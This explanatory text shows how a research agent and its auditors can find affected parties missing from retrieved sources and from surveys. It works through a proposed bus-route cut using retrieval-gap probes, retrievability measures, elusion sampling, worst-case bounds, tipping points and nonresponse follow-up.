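Some cases are hard to grade. A survey answer comes from the rider, but the city chose the question, so it fits best under "quoted". A report by a charity for carers counts as "author" only if carers run the charity. Otherwise it counts as "quoted" if it includes carers' own words, and as "mentioned" if it doesn't.

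### The bus route, party by party

Suppose the agent has 12 documents on the proposed cut: the council's proposal, the survey results, the bus company's passenger figures, a statement from the drivers' union, a report from the clinic and seven press stories. It checks them for nine parties on its expected list.

| Party | What the agent finds | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers | The union's statement about lost jobs | Author |
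| Account riders | 950 survey answers | Quoted |
| Cash riders | 50 survey answers | Quoted |
| Shopkeepers on the route | A reporter's remark that shops may lose trade | Mentioned |
| Clinic patients | The clinic's estimate of how many would struggle to attend | Mentioned |
| Patients who work nights | Nothing | Absent |
| Cleaners going home from night shifts | A press story about their pay | Absent |
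| Carers who would have to drive a relative | Nothing | Absent |
| The neighbouring district's taxpayers | Nothing | Absent |

One of the documents is a story about the cleaners, but it doesn't mention the bus, so the agent counts them as absent. If the agent had only checked whether cleaners appear, it would have counted them as present.

Cash riders get the same grade as account riders, although they were about one-eighth as likely to answer the survey. The grades show whether a party appears and in whose words, but not whether it appears in proportion to its size, so the agent still needs the passenger count.

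Five of the nine parties appear in some form. The agent should judge the four absences by what each party could lose and whether anyone else is likely to speak for it, rather than by the percentage of parties covered. If the same four were the only ones absent from a list of 40, coverage would be 90%, but their absence would be just as serious. The carers come first because they have no organization and may have to give up paid work. The district's taxpayers might each lose less, and their council can write to the city.

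Some of the grades will be wrong. If the model wrongly reports a mention in 1% of documents, a party that is absent from all of them has an 11% chance of at least one false mention over 12 documents and an 87% chance over 200. Step 3 should catch most of these errors, since each false mention comes with a passage that someone can read.

A wrong grade of "absent" is harder to catch because there is no passage to inspect. The model might miss the cleaners because the press calls them "domestic staff", or because a reporter describes "people on the first bus" without saying who they are. An auditor can estimate how often the model misses passages by finding, say, 20 relevant ones by hand and counting how many the model also finds. If it finds 18, it misses about 10% of passages like those.

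Longer lists also produce more false alarms. The cruder checker in the clinical study listed about 62 facts per consultation without filtering out minor ones, and it wrongly flagged 98.7% of the complete notes. When Fox and colleagues widened their own rule to include less serious facts, detection rose to 59.0%, but the false alarm rate rose to 35.7%. If an agent reports every absent party to the city, including those only slightly affected, the list could become so long that nobody reads it and the carers are overlooked.

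The agent should run the same checks on its own finished report and note where each party appears. In the clinical study, the hardest omissions to detect were facts missing from the section where they belonged but present elsewhere in the note. The four-step procedure caught none of the 57 notes with this kind of omission. Similarly, a report on the bus route could mention carers in its background section but leave them out of its list of costs. A check of the whole report would find the mention, but a council member who read only the costs would not learn about the carers.

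### A transcript is a complete answer key

The agent's report can be checked against the pages it read, much as the clinical study checked the note against the transcript.

Checking the sources is harder than checking a scribe's notes. The transcript contains everything the scribe should have recorded, and a model can extract nearly all of it. When Fox and colleagues tested their extraction step on consultations they had written themselves, it recovered 646 of the 650 facts the human authors had listed. Nobody can run that test on an expected list of affected parties, because no document names everyone a bus closure will affect.

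Suppose the sources omit ten affected parties. If the expected list names six of them and each check has a 90% chance of being right, the agent will detect about five. It won't check for the other four, so more accurate checks wouldn't find them. The list may well name fewer than six.

The grade "absent" also means something different here. In the clinical study, every fact on the list had come up in the consultation, so any fact missing from the note had been omitted. The neighbouring district's taxpayers may be absent from the sources because the closure won't cost them anything. The agent can't tell from the documents whether that is the reason, so it should report the absence as a question for the district, not as a finding that somebody left the taxpayers out.

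Deciding which absences are serious is also harder. When two models graded the importance of clinical details without written criteria, their agreement scored only 0.18, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In a separate comparison, two other models that used written criteria scored 0.66. A city could write similar criteria for affected parties, such as lost income, missed medical care and whether the harm can be undone. But weighing a carer's lost wages against a shopkeeper's lost trade is partly a value judgment, so the city should settle the criteria before it sees which parties are absent.

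Finally, "absent" means only absent from the 12 documents the agent opened. The retriever might have failed to return a carers' forum that is in the search index and contains fifty complaints about the route.

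## Probing a search system for what it does not return

If the carers' forum, with its fifty complaints, is in the search index but the agent's searches never return it, checking the agent's report against the documents it fetched won't reveal the omission. *Re:CAP* (Joshi, Bhathena and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an assistant asked about a central bank's decision. It might rely on the official statement and the main news story but miss the recorded dissents and new economic projections in the same collection.

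### Why more results may not help

Asking a search system for 500 results instead of ten only extends the same ranking, so it can still miss relevant documents. This applies to both dense retrievers and older methods such as BM25. Dense retrievers, which many current systems use, convert each query and document into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents the text, and return the documents whose embeddings are closest to the query's. BM25 scores documents by the words they share with the query. If the query is "effects of the bus closure", a post that reads "I gave up my Tuesday shifts to drive Dad to dialysis" shares no words with it and could rank 40,000th.

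The extra results may also repeat what the agent already has. *Search for Coverage* (Ju, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that standard training pulls a query and its relevant documents into a narrow region of the embedding space. The top documents can then look different while containing similar facts. A twelfth press story about the council's savings is relevant to the closure, but it may not mention anyone new.

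Spitz (2026) notes in *A Systematic Multi-Domain Evaluation of Document Retrievers* that retrievers with one embedding per text mathematically can't represent every possible combination of top results unless the embeddings are large enough. An agent may therefore need separate queries to find the drivers' statement and the carers' thread.

Joshi and colleagues measured how much a longer list helps by running BM25 on two test collections for which people had already identified the relevant documents. Each HotPotQA question needs two Wikipedia passages, while TREC-COVID has an average of about 493 relevant research papers per question.

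| Results fetched per question | Relevant passages found, HotPotQA | Relevant papers found, TREC-COVID |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 59.7% | 1.4% |
| 100 | 79.1% | 9.1% |
| 500 | 87.2% | 24.1% |
| 1,000 | Not tested | 32.6% |

A longer list of results contained most of the passages for the narrow questions, but even 1,000 results left out two-thirds of the relevant COVID papers. The question of whom a bus closure affects is more like the COVID questions, because the answer may be spread across many documents.

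### How Re:CAP looks for gaps

Re:CAP leaves the retriever as it is and asks it further questions. Joshi and colleagues, who work at the bank JPMorgan Chase, designed it as a loop:

1. The RAG system answers the original question as usual, in most of the tests from ten documents.
2. A language model lists the topics in the answer, then adds any that appear in the ten documents but not in the answer. This list is the topic registry. Including the second group keeps the loop from blaming the retriever for topics that the answering model left out. The model also lists the names, numbers and dates in the question and answer.
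3. The model writes five gap questions about relevant topics missing from the registry. Each must contain an item from the list of names, numbers and dates, word for word. Some questions loosen a condition in the original question, some tighten it, and some look for evidence against the answer.
4. The same retriever fetches 50 documents for each gap question, and the system discards those it has already seen.
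5. A judge model labels each remaining document as a new topic, a new subtopic, redundant, irrelevant or contradictory. New topics and subtopics join the registry and the list of gaps.
6. The loop returns to step 3. It normally stops when a round finds nothing new, after three rounds, or when the registry reaches 50 topics.

In one example, a user asked why Tyler Technologies' share price had fallen. The first answer covered government budget cuts, disappointing earnings and analysts' downgrades. The gap questions turned up a share buyback plan, an acquisition and the risk of cyberattacks. A second round added nothing new, so the loop stopped.

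### What the probes recovered

Joshi and colleagues also tested Re:CAP on MuSiQue, a set of questions that each require facts from two to four passages. Re:CAP found 90.1% of the necessary passages while examining about 238 documents per question. An ordinary search combining BM25 with a dense retriever found 77.2% in its top 500 results. A stronger dense retriever reached 85.4%, so part of Re:CAP's advantage over the ordinary search was due to that search's weaker retriever.

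On TREC-COVID, Re:CAP examined about 378 documents per question and found 22.1% of the relevant papers, slightly fewer than BM25's top 500 and far fewer than its top 1,000. But 21.2% of the relevant papers its probes found were missing from the combined top 500s of BM25, a dense retriever and a hybrid of the two. Re:CAP found at least one such paper for 49 of the 50 questions. Longer lists from the other retrievers might have included some of these papers.

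Three annotators read 123 recovered documents that all three retrievers had missed, most of them from TREC-COVID. They judged by majority vote that 78.9% added information the original answer lacked. On two live systems, the figure was 73.9% of 180 documents that the judge model had marked as filling a gap. The annotators saw only documents the loop had found, so neither figure measures how much the loop missed.

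In another test, the researchers deleted relevant passages from the first ten results, and the loop found at least 98% of them again. But the retriever had ranked all of these passages in the top ten for the original question, so they were easy to find. The test therefore provides little evidence about whether the loop would find a post that ranks 40,000th.

The number of gaps is a poor warning sign. On one of the live systems, Re:CAP found at least one gap for 197 of 200 questions, so finding a gap is normal. The count also varies between identical runs. Three such runs on MuSiQue averaged 3.77 gaps per question, with a standard deviation of 0.19 between runs. Replacing the hybrid retriever with BM25 alone raised the average by only 0.28, or about 1.5 times that standard deviation. An agent can learn more from which topics are missing than from how many.

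An audit takes 250 to 500 model calls per question and cost between $0.59 and $2.05 on the test collections. Joshi and colleagues recommend running it on a sample of questions, for example before changing a search index, rather than on every request. A city could also afford to run one when deciding whether to close a bus route.

### Parties that the loop could overlook

Re:CAP is designed to find missing topics, and some of its design choices could hide missing people. Every gap question has to contain a name, number or date from the original question or the first answer. This rule helps with chains of facts, and removing it lowered the share of passages found on MuSiQue by 8.6 percentage points. But it ties the search to the first answer. In one failure, the first answer wrongly named the Romanian actor Toma Caragiu as the star of a film, so the gap questions were about him and the search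 never reached the right person, Zoe Kazan. A first answer about the bus route would mostly name the council, the bus company and the union, which the agent already knows about.

The registry also records kinds of information instead of individual cases. Once it contains "effects on patients", the judge may label a document about patients who work nights as redundant. Similarly, for a question about children with COVID-19, the judge labelled a paper with children's laboratory results as redundant, although all three annotators thought it added new information.

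The loop also discards documents labelled "contradictory". If the first answer says that patients can easily use another bus, a carer's account of why they can't might get that label. An agent looking for affected parties should keep such documents and read them first.

Joshi and colleagues tested Re:CAP only in English and have not studied whether the questions are biased towards particular demographic groups or places.

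### How easily a search reaches a document

An auditor who knows of a document can ask how often searches return it. Azzopardi and Vinay (2008), in *Retrievability*, introduced a measure of how accessible a search system makes each document in a collection. In its simplest form, a document's retrievability is:

r(d) = number of queries that return d in the top k results / number of queries

Suppose an auditor runs 200 queries about the bus route and checks the top ten results of each. The union's statement appears for 60 of the queries, so its retrievability is 0.30. The carers' thread appears for only one, so its retrievability is 0.005. Retrievability is therefore an inclusion probability for the search stage, and its value depends on which queries the auditor runs.

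According to *Measuring the retrievability of digital library content* (Jahani, 2024), most research on how people use digital libraries has relied on user studies or activity logs, which do not examine retrievability. A log shows that nobody opened the carers' thread, but not whether any search could have returned it.

Choosing the queries is the hard part. *From Topology to Retrieval* (2025) notes that documents unlike typical queries are harder to retrieve. In *T-Retrievability*, Chang, Meng and Ganguly (2025) used about 100,000 real Bing queries, because earlier studies had mostly made up queries from words in the documents. They measured inequality between documents with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every document is equally retrievable and close to 1 if a few get nearly all the exposure. The coefficient ranged from 0.39 to 0.47 across five retrieval systems.

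Some of that inequality is harmless, because some documents answer more questions than others. To allow for this, Chang and colleagues also calculated the coefficient within 5,000 groups of similar queries. SPLADE, which had the most equal exposure overall, had the least equal exposure on average within these groups. An auditor could therefore reach opposite conclusions about the same system depending on how they grouped the queries.

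Using many real queries may reduce the bias towards particular topics, as Chang and colleagues argue, but it doesn't help people who rarely use a search engine, since another 100,000 queries from the same users would leave them out again. To check whether a search system omits a particular party, an auditor should write queries that the party's documents ought to answer and see whether those documents appear.

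### Predicting blind spots from embeddings

ARGUS is a system that tries to find hard-to-retrieve names before anyone runs a search. In *With Argus Eyes*, Taghavi, Modarressi and colleagues (2026) first measured how often dense retrievers find the entities they should. Their targets were people, places and other entities with English Wikipedia pages, and their queries were related entities. For example, a search based on the page for Romanesque architecture should find a Romanesque church. They mixed each target with 799 entities that had no direct link to the query and checked whether the retriever ranked the target in the top 50.

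An entity's Retrieval Probability Score is the share of related queries that succeed. Chance alone would give 50/800, or about 6%. Contriever, a widely used retriever, averaged about 11%.

Taghavi and colleagues then trained small models to predict this score from an entity's embedding. The predictions correlated with the measured scores at 0.64 to 0.78, depending on the retriever. ARGUS applies the predictor to every name in a document collection and flags those with a predicted score below 0.3. For each flagged name, it fetches background text from Wikipedia and adds expanded copies of the document to the index.

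This improved search results for all eight retrievers tested, and the choice of text appears to matter. On part of one benchmark, random encyclopedia text raised the ranking score of a retriever called BGE-M3 from 10.4 to 10.9, while text about the flagged names raised it to 13.9.

The method is less suited to finding omitted people. Everything in the training sample had a Wikipedia page, and the software looks for proper names. A group such as "people who drive a relative to the clinic" has neither. The flags also aren't very selective. In the results for four retrievers, ARGUS expanded 49% to 96% of the names it extracted. A flag on the carers' group would mean little if the council and the bus company had one too. An operator could still use the same remedy by adding a short description to the forum thread, such as "effects of the hospital bus closure on unpaid carers", but somebody would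 first have to know that the thread existed.

### Comparing a collection with what people ask

Re:CAP and ARGUS look for documents that a collection already holds. Chan, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, looked for subjects that a collection lacks. They compared 387 articles on mindline.sg, Singapore's national mental health platform, with 978 questions that people had posted anonymously on a related forum. GPT-4o assigned each article and question to one of 368 subtopics, and each subtopic then received a gap score:

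gap = [log(1 + posts) / largest log(1 + posts)] × [log(388 / (articles + 1))]^1.5

The score's first factor measures demand for a subtopic relative to the most popular subtopic. The second factor is larger when fewer articles cover the subtopic. Chan and colleagues combined this score with a model's rating of how useful the existing articles were. The largest gap concerned self-critical thoughts and low self-worth.

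To test the method, the researchers added AI-written articles and a few from Britain's health service, either where the scores showed gaps or at random. In their best search set-up, adding 162 targeted articles raised the score to about 95% of that for a collection of 8,027. Reaching the same level with random additions took 898 articles. Part of the advantage of targeting may come from the test itself, because the same model used the same criteria to choose the targeted articles and to score the search results.

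A city could do the same with calls to its transport helpline. If many callers ask how to reach the clinic without the bus and no document covers this, the agent has found a gap in its collection. But the formula can't detect people who never ask. If nobody posts about a subject, the first factor is log(1), or zero, so the gap score is zero even if no articles cover that subject. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that the forum mainly reflects young people's concerns, while the platform also serves adults dealing with parenting, money problems or grief. Similarly, carers who have never taken the bus have no reason to call a bus helpline.

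### Reading a sample of what the search left behind

Lawyers face a similar problem when they must find the relevant documents among millions for a lawsuit. After software has selected the likely ones, reviewers can read a random sample of the rest, which is called an elusion test. The sample can include documents that no query would have returned, whereas the estimates of unseen kinds depend on what the searches found.

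If a share p of the unreturned documents matter, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none of them is (1 − p)^1000. This chance falls to 5% when:

(1 − p)^1000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.003

If an auditor samples 1,000 unreturned documents and finds none relevant, they can say with 95% confidence that no more than about 0.3% of all unreturned documents are relevant. In a collection of a million, the search could still have missed up to about 3,000 relevant documents.

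This offers little reassurance about a small group. If the million unreturned documents include the carers' fifty posts, a sample of 1,000 has about a 5% chance of containing any of them. The auditor would have to read about 58,000 documents to raise that chance to 95%.

Narrowing the pool makes a random sample much more likely to include the missing posts. Suppose 5,000 of the unreturned documents mention the hospital or the bus, including all fifty posts. A random sample of 1,000 of these would miss every post only about once in 70,000 tries. But the pool would exclude a post that says only "the 5:30 stops in March", so the auditor should also take a smaller sample from the remaining documents.

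The calculation assumes that the reader recognizes every document that matters. If the reader is a model that detects only three-quarters of them, the limit rises from 0.3% to 0.4%, or 4,000 in a million. The auditor also needs access to the whole index. An agent that uses a public search engine can't draw random documents from the engine's index, so only the engine's operator can run this check.

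### Different opinions from the same people

An experiment at Amazon shows why an agent shouldn't take a wide range of opinions in its results as a sign that every affected party is represented. Agrawal, Nakkiran and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation Must Move Beyond Factual Grounding to Represent Diverse Opinions*, used more than 10,000 documents from forums where online sellers discuss fees and policies. A language model split each document by subject and labelled each section with the opinion it expressed and details of the author, such as the size and age of their business. The researchers compared the top 20 search results from an index of these labelled sections with the top 20 from the original documents.

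| Average over 48 questions | Original documents | Enriched documents |
|---|---|---|
| Spread of opinion (standard deviation on a scale from −30 to +30) | 9.1 | 11.6 |
| Results that mention the subject of the question | 24.8% | 35.4% |
| Revenue bands with at least one result | 78.3% | 68.1% |
| Lengths of time in business with at least one result | 81.2% | 75.6% |

The enriched results contained a wider range of views, but the sellers expressing them were less varied. Large sellers can disagree strongly about a fee while small sellers are missing from the results.

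The fall in demographic coverage may be less serious than it looks, because coverage rose among results that mentioned the subject of the question, by 9.6% for revenue and 31.6% for time in business. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that much of the original index's apparent breadth came from irrelevant documents. This is reasonable, since a small seller's post about packaging doesn't represent small sellers' views on fees. But an agent that measured only the range of opinion would have missed both the overall fall and the rise among relevant results.

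Agrawal and colleagues also judged the results by how closely their mix of positive and negative views matched that of the whole collection. They acknowledge that this measure treats the collection as a sample of the population. For the bus survey, a retriever that matched the collection perfectly would return a set of answers in which 58% supported the cut and 5% came from cash riders.

### One query for each party

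An agent that has listed the parties it expects to be affected can search for each one directly instead of relying on a general query to return them. Nobody has tested the method below on affected parties.

The agent should write several queries per party, including some in the words that party's members would use. In Chan and colleagues' study, the best search set-up rewrote people's informal questions before searching. The researchers think this helped because it brought the questions closer to the professional language of the articles. To find posts by carers, the agent should instead reword professional language into the informal language carers use.

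| Party | Words an official report might use | Words its members might use |
|---|---|---|
| Carers | "Informal carers", "patient transport" | "Driving Dad to dialysis", "had to drop a shift" |
| Night cleaners | "Shift workers", "early services" | "First bus home", "stuck there till six" |
| Shopkeepers | "Retail footfall" | "Takings are down", "nobody walks past now" |

A dense retriever can match texts that use different words, but the exact words still matter. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) reports that these systems favor literal matches, short documents and information near the beginning. A long thread in which a carer first mentions the bus in the fortieth post is therefore less likely to be returned, even with a good query. An operator can reduce the problem by indexing each post separately.

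If many people on the eastern estates speak Portuguese at home, the agent should also search in Portuguese. A model can draft the queries, but the wording may reflect a stereotype of how night cleaners talk, so someone who knows them should correct it.

The agent then has to apply the presence checks from the expected list to the results, because a retriever that always returns its ten closest documents will do so even when none of them concerns carers. It can also test its queries on documents it knows about. Suppose an auditor browses the forum and collects 20 posts by carers. If the general query finds one of them and the carers' queries find 14, an empty result from the carers' queries is much better evidence that the index has no similar posts than an empty result from the general query. As with the clinic's paper files, unknown cases may be harder to find than known ones.

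Searching for each group separately changes the proportions of what the agent reads. If it reads ten documents about carers and ten about account riders, the two groups may still differ in size, so the agent has to correct for how it chose the documents before it estimates anything about riders as a whole.

None of these searches can find an account that isn't in the index. Joshi and colleagues note the same limit in Re:CAP, which detects gaps in retrieval but not in the collection. If the carers' queries reliably retrieve known posts but find nothing about this closure, the agent should try a second collection that was gathered differently, such as the clinic's complaints log. If the log doesn't mention the closure either, the clinic's receptionist could ask the next twenty people who bring in a relative how they would get there without the bus.

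## Bounding the effect of the missing parties and asking a sample of them

Interviewing people at the clinic takes time and money, so the agent should first work out whether their answers could change the city's decision. Some groups are too small to change it, whatever their members think.

### Best and worst cases

Suppose that no cash rider answered the bus survey, and that the city will cut the route only if most riders support the cut. Among the 7,000 account riders, 60% do. If c is the share of the 3,000 cash riders who support it, overall support is:

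0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × c = 42% + 0.3 × c

Overall support is 42% if every cash rider opposes the cut and 72% if every cash rider favors it, so the true figure must lie between these two worst-case bounds. Statisticians have used such bounds since at least 1950, and Charles Manski popularized them in economics (Coppock, Gerber and colleagues, *Combining Double Sampling and Bounds to Address Nonignorable Missing Outcomes*, 2017).

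The gap between the bounds is 30 points, which is the cash riders' share of all riders. Another 4,000 answers from account riders would not narrow the gap.

The bounds of 42% and 72% also depend on the assumption that the 950 account riders who answered are typical of the 6,050 who did not. Without that assumption, the city knows only that 570 riders support the cut and 380 oppose it, and the bounds widen to 5.7% and 96.2%.

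The agent may need only an upper limit on the size of the missing group. If cash riders are a share w of all riders, overall support can't fall below (1 − w) × 60%, which is more than half whenever w is less than one-sixth. The bus company could divide a week's cash takings by the fare to get the number of cash trips, and there can't be more cash riders than cash trips. If the number of cash trips were below a sixth of the number of all riders, cash riders could not overturn the majority.

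Percentages suit this method because they can't go below 0 or above 100. Carers' lost wages have no fixed upper limit, so the agent would have to choose one, and the worst case would depend on its choice.

### The tipping point

Overall support reaches 50% when 42% + 0.3 × c = 50%, which gives c = 26.7%. The majority turns against the cut if fewer than about 27% of cash riders support it. In a sensitivity analysis, the analyst looks for such a tipping point by varying the unknown quantity until the conclusion changes, then asks whether that value is plausible.

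Sometimes there is no tipping point. If 75% of account riders supported the cut, overall support would be 52.5% even if every cash rider opposed it. The city would still have to consider how the cut affects cash riders, but it would not need their answers to know that most riders support it.

When a tipping point exists, the agent has to judge which values are plausible. The result can depend heavily on that judgment.

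| Assumption about cash riders | Their support | Overall support |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 to 100% | 42 to 72% |
| No more supportive than account riders | 0 to 60% | 42 to 60% |
| Within 20 points of account riders | 40 to 80% | 54 to 66% |
| Within 10 points of the 20% that a similar city found | 10 to 30% | 45 to 51% |

Only the third assumption settles the question. But even an allowance of twenty points is too small if the true figure for cash riders is 20%, as in the original case, and the majority found under that assumption is then wrong too. An agent that already knows the tipping point could also be tempted to pick a range that stays on one side of it, so it should write down the range and the reasons for it before calculating the tipping point.

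*Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error* (Dominitz and Manski, 2024) shows how much such ranges matter in a real poll. In summer 2024, the New York Times and Siena College interviewed 1,532 registered voters about the presidential election after trying to reach more than 113,000, a response rate of about 1.4%. Among those who chose Donald Trump or Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump.

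| Assumption about people who did not respond | Support for Trump |
|---|---|
| They resemble those who did | 54.4% ± 2.5 |
| None | 50.1% ± 49.3 |
| Between 30% and 70% of them support Trump | 50.1% ± 19.7 |
| Their support for Trump is 0 to 10 points lower | 49.5% ± 5.1 |

The first margin covers only sampling error. The other three also allow for the largest bias each assumption permits. The last assumption reflects a suspicion that supporters of the trailing candidate are less willing to answer, and it is enough to remove Trump's lead.

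Dominitz and Manski base their range of 30% to 70% on a Pew survey in which about two-thirds of voters identified with a party, split evenly between the two. Only 4% of the people sampled responded to that survey, so the range for people who don't answer polls is based on the few who do. An agent could easily make the same mistake by basing its range for cash riders on what the local press says about them.

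When analysts have no idea how nonrespondents would answer, Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the midpoint of the bounds, because it has the smallest worst-case error. For the bus route, the midpoint is 57%. A city given only that number would take it as a reason to go ahead, even though the bounds allow a majority either way. For a yes-or-no decision, the agent should therefore report the lower bound, the upper bound and the tipping point.

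### The agent's reading as a sample

Bounds can also cover documents the agent never opened. The first documents a research agent reads affect what it looks for next. If the first three praise the cut, it may search for more about savings and stop before it reaches a complaint.

*Search Shapes Conclusions* (Xiao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) treats the documents an agent reads as a sample from a candidate pool, a set of documents the auditor fixes in advance. Each document has a score from −1 to 1 for how strongly it opposes or supports a claim. The aim is to estimate the pool's average score from the few documents the agent opened.

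Their method, Causal Evidence Selection Correction (CESS), starts with a model that predicts every document's score before the search begins. During the search, the software records the chance that the agent would choose each document and the chance that it would continue to each round. The method then corrects the average prediction using the errors it finds in the opened documents:

estimate = average prediction + (1/K) × Σ (actual score − predicted score) / (N × p × s)

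N is the number of documents in the pool, and K is the maximum number of rounds. For each opened document, p is the chance that the agent would choose it in that round, and s is the chance that the search would reach that round. Dividing by p gives more weight to documents that the agent was unlikely to open. Dividing by s gives more weight to documents opened in late rounds, which many searches never reach.

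Suppose the pool has ten documents about the bus route, six that support the cut (+1) and four that oppose it (−1), so the true average is 0.2. The agent opens only one document. Each supporting document has a 15% chance of being opened, and each opposing document has a 2.5% chance. Without correction, the expected score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, which makes the evidence look almost unanimous.

If the model predicts 0 for every document, the correction gives a supporting document a value of 1 / (10 × 0.15) = 0.67 and an opposing one a value of −1 / (10 × 0.025) = −4. The agent opens a supporting document 90% of the time, so the average over many searches is 0.9 × 0.67 − 0.1 × 4 = 0.2, which is the correct figure. Xiao and colleagues prove that the corrected average is right in general if the recorded chances are right and every document has some chance of being opened.

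A single search can still give an estimate that is far off, such as −4, which is outside the scale. CESS therefore applies only part of the correction, about 55% in its main test, and limits the result to between −1 and 1. This makes the estimates less erratic, but they are no longer guaranteed to be right on average.

### How well the correction worked

The main test used 3,169 candidate studies and 200 questions from MS2, a benchmark built from reviews of medical studies. For the public-agent test, the researchers ran the Open Deep Research system on 36 debate topics and examined the first two documents it chose. They also ranked the same documents with supporting or opposing evidence first and measured how much the estimate changed.

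| | Average of documents read | Prediction alone | CESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| MS2: error | 0.174 | 0.257 | 0.158 |
| MS2: change with ranking | 0.245 | 0 | 0.148 |
| Public agent: error | 0.573 | 0.240 | 0.229 |
| Public agent: change with ranking | 0.585 | 0 | 0.075 |

CESS reduced the error by 9.2% on MS2 and by 60.1% with the public agent, compared with the average of the documents read. It reduced sensitivity to ranking by 39.4% on MS2 and by 87.2% with the public agent.

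What the agent read contributed little to the larger gains. With the public agent, the prediction alone accounted for almost all of the reduction in error. On MS2, reading helped, but the full correction without shrinkage had an error of 0.189, worse than no correction. In another test on debate topics with up to ten rounds, a simpler method had an error of 0.243, against 0.310 for CESS. The simpler method moved the average of the documents read three-quarters of the way towards the typical result for other questions.

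Relying on predictions is especially risky for omitted parties. If the model misjudges carers' posts and the agent seldom opens one, most of the model's error will remain in the estimate.

The method also needs a search tool that chooses documents partly by chance and records each document's probability of being chosen. Xiao and colleagues made this possible by replacing the public agent's search tool with a fixed set of documents. If an ordinary agent always opens the top three results, every other document has zero chance of being opened, and no weighting can correct for leaving those documents out.

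For documents with no chance of being opened, Xiao and colleagues use worst-case bounds. If ρ is the share of the pool that the agent can't reach, the pool's average lies between:

(1 − ρ) × average of reachable documents − ρ and (1 − ρ) × average of reachable documents + ρ

If the reachable documents average 0.3 and a fifth of the pool is unreachable, the pool's average is between 0.04 and 0.44, so the evidence leans towards support whatever the unreachable documents contain. In a simulation where the agent could reach only 3.6% of the documents on average, the bounds contained the true average all 16,000 times. But they were typically about 1.93 wide out of a possible 2, so they were almost certain to contain it.

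### Correcting an estimate and measuring what the search did

Xiao and colleagues prove that an auditor can't learn whether the search tool's ranking hides complaints about the bus route by running CESS on searches with two different rankings and comparing the results.

Suppose the agent reads documents that average 0.6 under one ranking and −0.2 under the other, from a pool whose average is 0.2. A perfect correction gives 0.2 both times, so the difference between the corrected estimates is zero, although the ranking changed the average of what the agent read by 0.8. Any method that recovers the same pool average under every ranking removes the effect the auditor wants to measure.

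The auditor has to run the agent under both rankings and compare the documents it opens. Xiao and colleagues did a similar experiment with 4,800 searches. Either the agent or a random draw chose the documents, and either the agent or a fixed limit of ten rounds ended the search. For the two models tested, the differences between corrected estimates correlated only weakly with the directly measured effect of letting the agent choose (rank correlations of 0.27 and 0.24).

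Neither approach gives any information about documents outside the pool. The auditor must fix the pool before the search, or someone could change the answer by adding or removing documents afterwards. The pool's average also counts documents rather than people, so twelve press stories about savings outweigh one report about 3,000 cash riders unless the auditor sets weights in advance. People who wrote nothing aren't in the pool, and the city can learn their views only by asking them or someone who knows.

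### Asking some of the people who stayed silent

Hansen and Hurwitz's *The Problem of Nonresponse in Sample Surveys* (1946, reprinted 2004) proposes mailing a cheap questionnaire to many people, then interviewing a random sample of those who don't reply. The paper works out how many questionnaires and interviews give the required precision at the lowest cost.

The sample has to be random, because a second online appeal would attract the cash riders most like those who answered the first. In the Dutch survey of living conditions, a month of extra effort to reach all the nonrespondents raised the response rate but made the sample less balanced. A surveyor with a fixed budget can learn more by persistently pursuing a few nonrespondents than by sending everyone another reminder.

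Nobody has a list of cash riders, so staff would have to find them on the buses. They could pick journeys at random and interview every fifth passenger who pays cash. Someone who rides five times a week is about five times as likely to be on a chosen journey as someone who rides once, so staff should ask passengers how often they travel and give frequent riders' answers proportionally less weight. For simplicity, the figures below assume that every cash rider is equally likely to be interviewed.

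| Cash riders interviewed | Supporters | Share | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 40 | 20% | About 14 to 26% |
| 60 | 12 | 20% | About 10 to 30% |

With 200 interviews, the whole interval is below the tipping point of 26.7%. With 60, the interval isn't entirely below that point, so the city can't rule out a majority for the cut.

The tipping point is also uncertain, because the 60% figure for account riders comes from 950 answers. With 200 interviews and both sources of sampling error included, the estimate of overall support is 48%, with an interval from about 45% to 51%. A majority probably opposes the cut, but the city can't yet be 95% sure. Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the account riders, so the city should now collect more answers from them, preferably also at random.

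### Testing whether the silent differ

Follow-up answers also make it possible to test explanations that no analysis of the original data could tell apart. Two explanations fitted the original answers from 50 cash riders equally well, but they lead to different predictions about the 2,950 who did not answer.

| | The 50 are typical | Opponents were four times as likely to answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supporters among the silent | 590 | 1,490 |
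| Supporters expected in a random 200 | 40 | 101 |

If everyone in the sample answers, 200 interviews would almost certainly show which is closer to the truth.

*An integrated approach to test for missing not at random* (Noonan, Adediran and colleagues, 2022) presents a test for cases with more variables. The test combines the original answers with the recovered ones and fits a model of who was missing the first time. If a person's answer helps predict whether it was missing, even after the model accounts for characteristics such as age or payment method, the data are missing not at random (MNAR).

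The test can easily miss smaller differences. In a simulation with 1,000 records, about 30% of them missing, researchers who recovered a random 30% of the missing answers would have detected the problem 49% of the time. Recovering every missing answer would have raised that to only 83%. A negative result is therefore weak evidence that people who didn't answer resemble those who did. For the bus decision, the estimate and its interval are more useful than the test.

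Noonan and colleagues raised the 49% to 60% by choosing whom to follow up. They sampled at random from silent people within a certain range of characteristics and compared them only with original respondents in the same range. Comparing them with all respondents can produce far too many false alarms. Such a sample is good for detecting a difference but doesn't represent everyone who was silent, so the city would need a different sample to estimate cash riders' support.

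### People who refuse again

Hansen and Hurwitz assumed that everyone in the follow-up sample would answer, and so did Noonan and colleagues. But some people refuse twice, and others can't answer, such as cash riders who speak little English and are interviewed without an interpreter.

Coppock and colleagues apply worst-case bounds to the people who still don't answer. Suppose 140 of the 200 sampled cash riders answer, 28 of them in support, and 60 refuse. If all 60 oppose the cut, support in the sample is 28 / 200 = 14%. If all 60 favor it, support is 88 / 200 = 44%. Ignoring sampling error, overall support is then between 46% and 55%. The follow-up narrows the range from 30 points to 9, which is the cash riders' share of all riders (0.3) multiplied by the share of the sample who refused (0.3).

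The remaining bounds still allow a majority for or against the cut, so the agent can calculate a new tipping point. At least 26 of the 60 refusers, or 43%, would have to support the cut for it to have a majority, but only 20% of the cash riders who answered did. The city might reasonably doubt that the refusers differ that much from the riders who answered, but it should say that this is a judgment.

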